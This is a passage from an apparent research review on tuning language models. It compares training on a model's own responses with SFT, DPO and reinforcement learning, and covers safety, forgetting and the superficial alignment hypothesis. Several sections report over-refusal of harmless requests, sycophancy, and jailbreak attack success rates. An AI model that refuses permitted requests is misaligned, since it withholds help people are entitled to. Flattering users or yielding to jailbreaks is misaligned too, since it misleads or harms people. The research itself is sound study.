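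The most demanding test of generalization concerned safety facts, such as the choking risk that whole cherry tomatoes pose to toddlers. During training, the teacher was given a relevant fact and the student was not, so the student had to learn to bring up such facts unprompted. The training facts covered medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test facts covered animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT outperformed SFT on two of three models and did about as well on the third. OPCT also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmless questions than before.

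These comparisons do not isolate the value of fresh samples, because OPCT also replaces SFT's loss with a score for every token, and the training settings differ. In the jailbreak experiments, SFT used ten times OPCT's learning rate and one response per prompt, while OPCT used three or eight. The higher learning rate could explain some of the lost ability. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with DPO or with reinforcement learning from preferences, so their results are little help in choosing preference pairs.

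### Authorship and freshness in one experiment

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, come closer to separating the effect of which model wrote a response from the effect of when it was written. They trained five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. The training prompts all came from the same dataset, but the responses came from a 70-billion-parameter model, from the model before training, or from the model as it changed during training. Their safety score, out of 100, penalizes both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The table gives averages over the five models.

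| Training responses | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Written by a larger model | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Written by the starting model | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Written by the current model | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Using responses written by the starting model instead of the larger model raised safety by 11 points, and fresh sampling added another 4. Training on the larger model's responses even made Qwen3-8B, the safest starting model, less safe. On one test, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 36% to 49%.

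Each step changes more than one thing. The starting model wrote its responses to harmful prompts under an instruction to refuse, and the team filtered out unsafe ones, so the remaining responses may have been safer examples. When the team moved to fresh samples, it also switched from SFT to a loss similar to OPCT's and searched among 30 instructions for one that made the teacher refuse reliably.

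The advantage of fresh samples was also less consistent against jailbreaks. Fu and colleagues tested the five models against four kinds of jailbreak, and fresh samples gave a lower average attack success rate than fixed responses in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and attack. The gains were clearest for attacks aimed at the first few words of a reply, which largely determine whether the model refuses. When an attacker kept revising its prompts based on the model's answers, fresh samples gave better results for two models and worse for three. Han and colleagues' near-perfect defence therefore may not carry over to other models, attackers or versions of the method.

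### Responses from older models

Developers often reuse safety data that an earlier model wrote. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call such data stale. The old responses may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, or they may be worse than what the new model can write. Irpan and colleagues compared SFT on stale responses with SFT on responses that the starting model had just written. Han and colleagues used the second method as their baseline.

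For sycophancy, the stale responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They worked less well than fresh responses on four of five models and equally well on the fifth. The damage was greatest on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and the rate at which it resisted users' wrong suggestions fell from 86.0% to 81.4%. Fresh responses raised that rate to 89.2% and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 89.1%.

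For harmful requests, the stale responses came from the previous generation of the same model family. Neither stale nor on-policy responses were consistently better. The table gives percentages for both on a set of jailbreaks and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled: stale | Fresh | Harmless requests answered: stale | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
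| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 | 33.7 | 81.9 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.1 | 11.0 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2 | 2.9 | 87.5 | 73.1 |

Irpan and colleagues suspect that the previous generation was not outdated enough to do much harm, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo was far behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simpler explanation is that much of the difference between the sources may be in how readily they teach a model to refuse, rather than how well they teach it to recognize harm. On all three models in the table, the data that led the model to refuse more harmful requests also led it to refuse more harmless ones. The same could be true of Wang and colleagues' results, since they tested only harmful requests.

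Irpan and colleagues also ran DPO with pairs in which the model had written both responses. The chosen response was its answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected response was its answer to the altered one. On jailbreaks, this often worked at least as well as SFT on fresh responses, though usually with more refusals of harmless requests. On sycophancy, it gave the best result of any method for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the share of wrong suggestions that the model resisted fell from 86.0% to 73.0%, which was lower than with the stale responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

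## Forgetting and transfer to new tasks

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Two models can reach the same accuracy on the new task while one loses far more of its older skills. Several research groups have found that training on a model's own responses protects those skills. Most of their experiments compare SFT with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each response and scores it 1 if correct and 0 if not. These experiments don't use preference pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

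### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The SFT responses for maths and chemistry came from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without the usual KL penalty. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on older skills such as general knowledge, following instructions and coding.

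At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their older skills, while the SFT models lost a good deal, especially after maths training. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost older skills after SFT on chemistry. The loss went beyond the format of the answers. On unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity between a model's internal representations and those of the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

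The proposed explanation is that many policies can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to where it started. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 45% of the time, a second correct answer 15% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the other two, they end up at 75% and 25%, and the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.51. If an outside teacher always writes the second answer, SFT pushes the model towards giving that answer every time. A model that does so is just as accurate, but its divergence from the old policy is 1.90.

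Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\Pi$ the set of policies that the model can represent and $P^*$ the set of policies that are always correct. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to

$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The proof treats each update as two steps. First, discarding the incorrect samples leaves the distribution of correct responses that is closest to the current policy. Second, the update moves the policy towards that distribution. Repeating the two steps leads to the closest policy that is always correct. Neural networks do not generally meet one of the theorem's conditions, which concerns the shape of $\Pi$, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result for a real model.

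### Whether distance predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also claim that $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ predicts how much a model forgets. This is the divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task alone. Such a rule would be useful because nobody can test every old skill of a large model.

The strongest support comes from a toy problem. A small three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any digit of the same parity counted as correct. Further training on the digits alone made it worse at classifying clothes. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting (R-squared of 0.96), and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. For the language models, the R-squared was 0.71.

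In the toy problem, changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, with R-squared values between 0.34 and 0.58. KL divergence in the opposite direction, the one in the theorem, had an R-squared of 0.93, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction over the other.

The team also used the toy problem to test whether reinforcement learning has any advantage of its own. They calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. In this setting, the differences in results came from the choice of training responses rather than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

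### Isolating the effect of on-policy data

The advantage of reinforcement learning is surprising because the method is mode-seeking, which suggests that it should abandon old behaviour quickly when a new mode offers more reward. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) examined this puzzle with a simulation in which the policy is a one-dimensional probability distribution. The target distribution had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task.

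When the policy started with a single peak over the old knowledge, SFT's forward KL caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning's reverse KL, as expected. By the time the policy had learned the new task, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The order reversed when the policy started with a second peak part of the way towards the new task. Forward KL stretched the second peak and then drew probability away from the old one, reducing the overlap by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact.

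Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, which already has many kinds of behaviour, resembles the policy with two humps. But when they moved the new task further from the second hump in the simulation, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. This limit matters for teaching a model new skills.

They then trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). The SFT responses were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, along with further maths problems and two sets of safety prompts. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, so a negative drop is an improvement.

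| Model and method | Countdown: gain, drop | IFEval: gain, drop | MMLU: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5, 36.4 | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5, −0.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4, −0.5 | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4, 29.2 | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9, −0.1 | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 |
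| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2, −0.3 | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 |

GRPO differs from SFT in three ways: it samples from the current policy, it usually includes a KL penalty, and it weights each response by how its reward compares with the group's. Chen and colleagues removed the last two in turn. Without the KL penalty, GRPO forgot about as little as before, except with Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, which has no group comparison, also forgot little. It often learned less too, which could explain some but not all of the difference. On Countdown, Qwen gained slightly more with REINFORCE than with SFT, and it lost nothing on other tasks, where it lost 29 points with SFT.

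SFT on the Countdown puzzle also made Llama 3.1 8B worse at ordinary conversation. The model won 41.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons before training, none after SFT, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle.

### Samples from the start and samples from each round

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models still forgot heavily after SFT on the starting model's own correct responses. If staying close to the starting model protects old skills, these responses should be ideal training data. By the reasoning in *RL's Razor*, they come from the distribution closest to $\pi_0$ among those that are always correct. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B dropped by 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's responses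 and 0.3 after GRPO.

SFT also moved the model much further from its starting point than GRPO did. On IFEval, the KL divergence from the starting model was 52.4 after SFT on Llama 3.2 1B's own responses, 61.1 after SFT on the larger model's responses, and 2.6 after GRPO. This is probably because SFT fits the particular texts in a fixed dataset, and a few samples per prompt represent a distribution poorly. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

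When the samples were refreshed at the start of every pass, Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learned IFEval and MMLU about as well as with ordinary SFT or better, and forgot little or nothing. This method takes less compute than full reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to generate new responses at every update. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

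Fu and colleagues' safety experiments fit this pattern, since fresh samples preserved reasoning better than the starting model's responses did. Tang and colleagues found that using fresh samples made little difference for SFT, but they measured only performance on the trained task. Fresh samples may help more with preserving old skills than with improving new ones.

The KL rule held up less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Of two Llama 3.2 1B models trained on MMLU, the one that lost 34.6 points had a smaller divergence than the one that lost 28.9. Pooling tasks may have partly weakened the correlation, because the SFT models' divergences were around 800 to 1,250 on Countdown and between 3 and 61 on the other two tasks. Still, a large divergence seems to be more a warning sign of forgetting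 than a reliable measure of it.

### Reinforcement learning can forget too

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found more forgetting after reinforcement learning than the earlier papers had. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse.

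SFT on 40,000 responses from Qwen3-32B had mixed effects on the Qwen model, which improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The same training made the Gemma model worse on every test outside maths. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the teacher and student match, since the teacher, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same family as the Qwen model. Their comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high.

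They explain transfer and forgetting by dividing a response into a choice of strategy and the execution of that strategy. In their simplified model, training changes the probability of strategy $z$ on a new prompt $x'$ according to how much the prompt resembles each training prompt $x_i$:

$$\pi(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

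The exponent $c$ measures how closely the new prompt resembles the training prompt. Suppose a model starts out using algebra half the time and trial and error the other half. Reinforcement learning on a single training prompt raises algebra to 90% on that prompt. If $c = 0.5$, algebra rises to 75% on the new prompt. The shift helps if the new task needs algebra and hurts if it needs trial and error, even though the model has lost neither skill.

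Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers favours every strategy that works on the training prompts, whereas SFT favours only those the teacher happened to use. If the teacher's strategies are unfamiliar to the student, SFT can therefore displace strategies that the student needs for other tasks.

Reinforcement learning also reduces the variety of strategies a model uses. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses from the Qwen base model with 16 from the RL-trained model on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

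### SFT with better-matched data and more of it

These results leave open whether models trained with SFT forget and transfer badly because of the loss or because of the data that researchers usually use. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether the data was the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 maths problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside maths, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams. Training with GRPO raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

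SFT first used one correct response per problem. Some responses came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO (the "RL-tuned" model). The second column excludes MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

| Training | Average of all 12 | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, all from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, half from each model | 35.4 | 41.9 |
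| SFT, 70% RL-tuned and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, all from the RL-tuned model | 38.7 | 43.2 |

The 70/30 mixture did best among these SFT datasets, so including some responses from a different model helped, but including too many hurt. Hou and colleagues conclude that responses from a model similar to the one being trained can be better than responses from a stronger model, and that adding some variety is better still. Li and Khashabi reached a similar conclusion using mixtures of on-policy and off-policy preference pairs.

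Without the two excluded benchmarks, the gap between GRPO and the best SFT mixture shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1%, most likely because it failed to give answers the scoring program could read. Much of the apparent failure to generalize may therefore be a failure to answer in the expected format.

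GRPO had also used far more data, with eight responses to every problem. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT the same number of responses, about 138,000, SFT on the RL-tuned model's text averaged 43.7 and GRPO 43.8. A mixture with 10% of its data from Qwen3-14B reached 44.4. The team presents this as SFT generalizing better than reinforcement learning. It is safer to conclude that SFT generalizes as well, because the lead of 0.6 points is about as large as its standard error and they trained each model only once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO 42.5.

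About 98,600 of the 138,000 responses had wrong final answers, yet training on the full set worked better than training on only the 39,600 correct ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that incorrect solutions still contain many valid steps. Repeating a smaller dataset to match the amount of computation did not give the same benefit, so the extra responses themselves seem to matter.

This experiment weakens the case for reinforcement learning as an algorithm more than the case for training on responses close to the model's own. Training on 138,000 responses from Qwen3-14B alone gave an average of only 36.7, seven points below the result with the same amount of text from the RL-tuned model. The team had to run reinforcement learning first to get the better data.

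Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, avoid that dependence by changing the expert's text. Their method starts with an expert's response and repeatedly proposes rewrites that keep its content or its correct answer. Let $x$ be the current version, $x'$ the proposed rewrite, $p$ the probability under the model about to be trained, and $\kappa(x'\mid x)$ the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The method accepts the rewrite with probability

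$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')\,\kappa(x\mid x')}{p(x)\,\kappa(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

If a rewrite and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the method always accepts a rewrite that is more probable under the model than the current text, and accepts one that is half as probable 50% of the time. The text gradually moves towards what the model might have written, while the information still comes from the expert. In a chemistry experiment, SFT on the rewritten responses led to higher accuracy and less forgetting than either SFT on the originals or an on-policy method that also used the expert data. Who first wrote a response may therefore matter less than how probable its final wording is under the model.

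### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of larger datasets to rare problem-solving methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each response, which yielded 138 methods, from factoring to random walks. A few were very common and many were rare. The RL-tuned model's data covered 101 methods with one response per problem and 132 with eight. Models trained on the larger sets also used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+.

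The team supports this account with a proof for a very simple transformer. The argument resembles Cheng and colleagues' argument about strategies. In the proof, each problem has several correct solutions, one common and the rest rare. Rewarding any correct solution teaches the model all of them equally, but SFT mostly teaches the common one unless the others appear often enough in the data. The SFT model then fails on a new problem that only a rare method can solve. In practice, reinforcement learning may teach the solutions less equally, since it reduced the number of strategies in Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model.

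In a controlled test, Hou and colleagues built a dataset from responses that used only the more common methods. The resulting model used rare methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, compared with 550 for a model trained on unfiltered data. It gave 40 correct responses that used them, compared with 108 for the other model. The filtered model therefore also succeeded less often when it tried rare methods, which could mean that it executed them badly or that it gave fewer readable answers. MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ are the two benchmarks where unreadable answers seem to have been common, so they are poorly suited to testing the explanation.

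### What carries over to preference pairs

In one test in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues used preference pairs to train their 3-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions. They used SimPO, a loss that raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's without a reference model. GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, and the rejected ones were another model's wrong answers. SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. A version of REINFORCE that trained only on the model's own correct responses, with no negative gradient to push other responses down, forgot as little as GRPO. On-policy data, rather than the negative gradient, therefore preserved old skills.

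The test covers only one model and one task, and it includes no pairs in which the model wrote both responses. DPO might forget less than SimPO because its loss measures each change in probability relative to the starting model.

The theorem about the closest policy does not transfer directly either. It applies only when responses are either right or wrong, whereas preference rewards are graded and the KL penalty already determines a single best policy. A learned reward model can also be wrong, so a policy trained only on its own samples can still drift towards bad behaviour. The practical lesson is more likely to carry over: with limited data, training a model on text it would rarely write tends to change it more than the task requires. This is consistent with the CROCO experiments, in which DPO on a model's own responses avoided the forgetting that followed SFT.

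### Preference tuning in one domain, testing in another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used preference data in all their tests of transfer. They compared three offline methods, DPO, ORPO and KTO, with PPO and GRPO, which sampled new responses and scored them with a reward model. ORPO adds a preference term to SFT, and KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B on one domain and tested them on another: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

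The largest shift was in summarization. The table shows how often a GPT-5 model preferred Llama's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries.

| Training data and method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Reddit, DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Reddit, GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| Reddit, PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Teacher's news summaries, SFT only | 95.7 | 83.4 |
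| Teacher's news summaries, DPO | 95.8 | 78.5 |
| Teacher's news summaries, GRPO | 87.2 | 80.2 |

In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, sampling fresh responses didn't reliably improve transfer. DPO and GRPO had almost identical win rates on news articles, and DPO did much better on Reddit posts. The gap between the two domains was therefore about 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO, from which Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in the training domain and that GRPO transfers better. But DPO's larger gap reflects its better results on Reddit, not worse results on news. DPO did better on news when the earlier SFT stage used both domains (68.5% to 60.7%), and GRPO did better when that stage used only news (63.1% to 56.8%).

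The bottom three rows use data from a larger "teacher" model, which summarized each news article. Its summary became the chosen response and the original reference summary became the rejected one, with no judge comparing them. These data gave by far the best results on news. SFT on the teacher's summaries alone did at least as well as any method that used the pairs, so the gain came from the chosen summaries, and contrasting them with the rejected ones added nothing.

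The subject of the teacher's text mattered more than its quality. DPO reached 62.9% on news when trained on teacher-written pairs for Reddit posts, about five points more than with the original Reddit pairs, and 78.5% when trained on teacher-written pairs for news. A tenth of the news data worked about as well as all of it.

The cooking test is one of the few that involve human-written preference pairs, since Reddit users wrote both answers in each engineering pair. DPO on these pairs left Llama's win rate on cooking questions almost unchanged, at 61.5% against 61.4% for the base model, while DPO on teacher-written cooking pairs raised it to 75.5%. The comparison between human and model writers is unfair because only the teacher's pairs were about cooking. With a judge that penalized answers in the wrong style for the subject, such as a recipe treated as an engineering problem, the win rate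 fell to 57.6% after training on the engineering pairs and rose to 79.0% after training on the cooking pairs.

Training on the teacher's text also reduced variety. For each of 500 articles, the team sampled 16 summaries from each Llama model and measured how much their meanings differed, with identical summaries scoring zero. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit pairs, and between 0.07 and 0.08 after offline training on the teacher's pairs. About 10% of the student's summaries followed one stock pattern, opening with "The article discusses" and going on to what "the author" argues or recommends. The same pattern appeared in 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 0.2% of the human ones. The judge did not penalize the repetition, because each summary reads well by itself.

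Online training kept more of the variety. Using a reward model trained on the same teacher-written pairs, PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25, about three times the offline figure. GRPO's win rate on news was also slightly higher than DPO's. This is the study's best evidence for on-policy sampling in preference tuning, though the online methods also had a KL penalty that kept them close to the starting model.

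In the safety test, most methods that used teacher-written responses led to safe answers on over 95% of requests about violence. DPO on Olmo 3 was an exception. SFT on the teacher's responses had brought the model's rate of safe answers to 95.6%. DPO, with those same responses as the preferred answers and the dataset's originals as the rejected ones, then lowered the rate to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95% with the same data.

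## The case that alignment tuning mostly changes style

In the experiments on data sources and transfer, some of what models learned was plainly style. Zephyr started answering a fill-in-the-blank question with a numbered list, and about a tenth of one Llama model's news summaries copied its teacher's stock phrasing. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, nearly everything alignment tuning teaches is style, and the knowledge and skills come from pretraining.

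### A model tuned on 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*, proposing that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model is trained on text in many formats, from encyclopedia articles to forum arguments, and tuning makes the helpful answer its default. If tuning only has to do this, a small set of examples should be enough.

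To test this, the team used SFT to train a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They took 600 examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses had a consistent style. For instance, the team dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person.

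Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

The team collected the competitors' answers in April 2023, so the comparison is out of date. The 43% includes ties, and crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%, so even then the result was less close than it sounds. Members of the team wrote 230 of the test prompts, and they acknowledge having been in contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts.

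The LIMA experiment showed that a strong base model needs only a thousand examples to give answers that people like. It did not show how a more heavily tuned model differs from its base model. The thousand examples also did not teach LIMA everything developers want. They included 13 safety examples, but the model responded safely to only six of ten malicious prompts.

### Comparing two models token by token

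Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured the difference between base and tuned models directly. The tuned model first answers a prompt by greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. At each position in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the prompt and the answer up to that point, and have it rank all the possible next tokens. They classify each position by the rank the base model gives to the token that the tuned model chose.

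The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b and its chat version over 1,000 prompts.

| Class of position | Base model's rank for the tuned model's token | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | First | 77.7% |
| Marginal | Second or third | 14.5% |
| Shifted | Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

Two other pairs of models, with the tuned version trained by SFT only, also had few shifted positions. The tokens that shifted most often were words such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", along with parts of refusals and safety warnings. Words that carry facts were mostly at unshifted positions.

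The differences were also concentrated near the start of the answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's chosen token ranked above fifth on average in the base model's list. Near the end of long answers, the base model could give that choice a probability close to one.

One short exchange shows what the classes mean. Asked who created Superman, a Llama-2 chat model began "Thank you for asking!", named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and called them American comic book "artists and writers". The greeting adds nothing to the answer, and "Thank" is among the tokens that tuning typically shifts. The names are the answer itself. At the word "artists", the 27th position, the two models gave the leading candidates these probabilities:

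| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (probably the start of "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The base model ranks "artists" third, so the position counts as marginal. The models differ here in wording, since Siegel and Shuster would be writers and artists in either order. But classifying words by rank can obscure large changes in probability. Tuning more than tripled the probability of "artists", yet the method still counts it among the words the base model was likely to produce.

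How small the change looks depends on which positions count as changed. In a 300-token answer, the percentages for Llama-2 imply about 23 shifted positions, but about 67 where the base model's first choice differed from the token in the answer.

The two models also received different prompts. The tuned model's prompt contained Llama-2's standard instructions to be respectful, honest and safe, while the base model's contained only the question in a simple template. Some of the greetings and warnings may therefore come from those instructions rather than from tuning, in which case the method overstates its effect.

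### The text that the base model reads

The main objection to the method is that it may understate how much tuning changes. By the 27th token of the Superman answer, the base model's context already contained a polite greeting, both creators' names and most of a sentence about them. Base models tend to continue text in the same style, so this one picked up the style whose effect the researchers wanted to measure. Without that text, it might have repeated the question or made up new ones, which Lin and colleagues list as common behaviors of base models.

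The 77.7% figure is therefore not the share of the answer the base model would have written by itself. If the two models agreed with that probability at each position, independently of the others, the base model would reproduce the first 20 tokens only about 0.6% of the time. Once it diverged from the tuned model's text, it would be continuing a different answer.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the same design to study reinforcement learning and describes the tuned model's text as a "reference path". On this reading, the comparison measures how much the base model would have to adapt to follow that path. This is a weaker claim than saying the two models behave alike.

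The objection also suggests another reason the differences fade later in an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning matters most for the first tokens. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes the same decline but attributes it to context, because a longer stretch of the tuned model's text makes up for the base model's lack of tuning. Both explanations fit the measurements. Later tokens may also be easier for any model to predict, and Lin and colleagues give no baseline, such as how often two unrelated base models agree on the same text.

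The share of shifted positions can support opposite conclusions unless it is compared with a baseline. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' analysis on models trained for reasoning and finds that SFT left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%. These figures are close to theirs, but the paper presents this as a large change because reinforcement learning with GRPO moved the model much less. It also finds that many of SFT's shifts affected content as well as presentation.

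Part of Lin and colleagues' argument still holds despite the objection. Although a base model can copy a greeting's tone from the preceding text, it cannot copy a fact that the text has not yet mentioned. In another of their examples, the answer to the question was "Chihuahua", and the base model could produce that answer fluently from the opening "Thank you for asking! The" alone. The information must already have been in the base model. The method cannot establish how readily a base model would reach such an answer without the opening. Testing that requires having the base model write the whole response.

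### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

Lin and colleagues' second experiment used a method called URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts about 1,000 tokens of fixed text before every question. The text consists of general instructions and three sample exchanges. In one, the assistant lists types of renewable energy, and in another it advises a detective on lawful interrogation. In the third, it declines to explain how to torture a friend who stole some money and suggests better ways to respond. The answers are friendly, and the two longer ones have a greeting, a numbered list and a closing summary.

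The team tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions, 200 of them meant to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's models scored the answers to those 200 on safety and the answers to the other 800 on five qualities, including helpfulness, all on a scale of 1 to 5. The table compares each prompted base model with a tuned version of the same model.

| Base model | Helpfulness: URIAL | Tuned | Safety: URIAL | Tuned | Average of all six: URIAL | Tuned |
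|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | 4.57 | 4.36 | 4.92 | 4.75 | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.72 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a bare template instead of URIAL's text, Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 and Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33. Having examples explained only part of URIAL's gain. Llama-2-7b averaged 3.18 with plainly written examples and 3.72 with examples chosen for their similarity to each question, so the style of the examples mattered more than their subject.

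People who compared 100 pairs of answers from the Mistral models preferred URIAL's 20.0% of the time and the tuned model's 8.9% of the time, and called the rest ties. This suggests that the automatic scores were not simply an artefact of the judge. The safety scores are weaker evidence for the hypothesis because URIAL's prompt goes beyond style. It includes an instruction not to give harmful or illegal content, and one of its three examples is a refusal.

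URIAL has also done less well in another test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it on all of MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' instructions. Base models with URIAL did significantly worse than tuned models on the second turn, possibly because none of URIAL's examples contains a follow-up question. Lin and colleagues had reported that URIAL could handle longer conversations, but their evidence was a single case study.

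One result from the MT-Bench tests also favours the superficial view. With well-chosen sampling settings, one Mistral base model could follow instructions without any examples. Some of the apparent gap between base and tuned models may therefore come from how researchers sample from the base model.

Lin and colleagues found that models prompted with URIAL were weak at coding and maths. They accept that tuning may still be necessary for these skills and for work as an agent.

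### Nudging a base model with a few words

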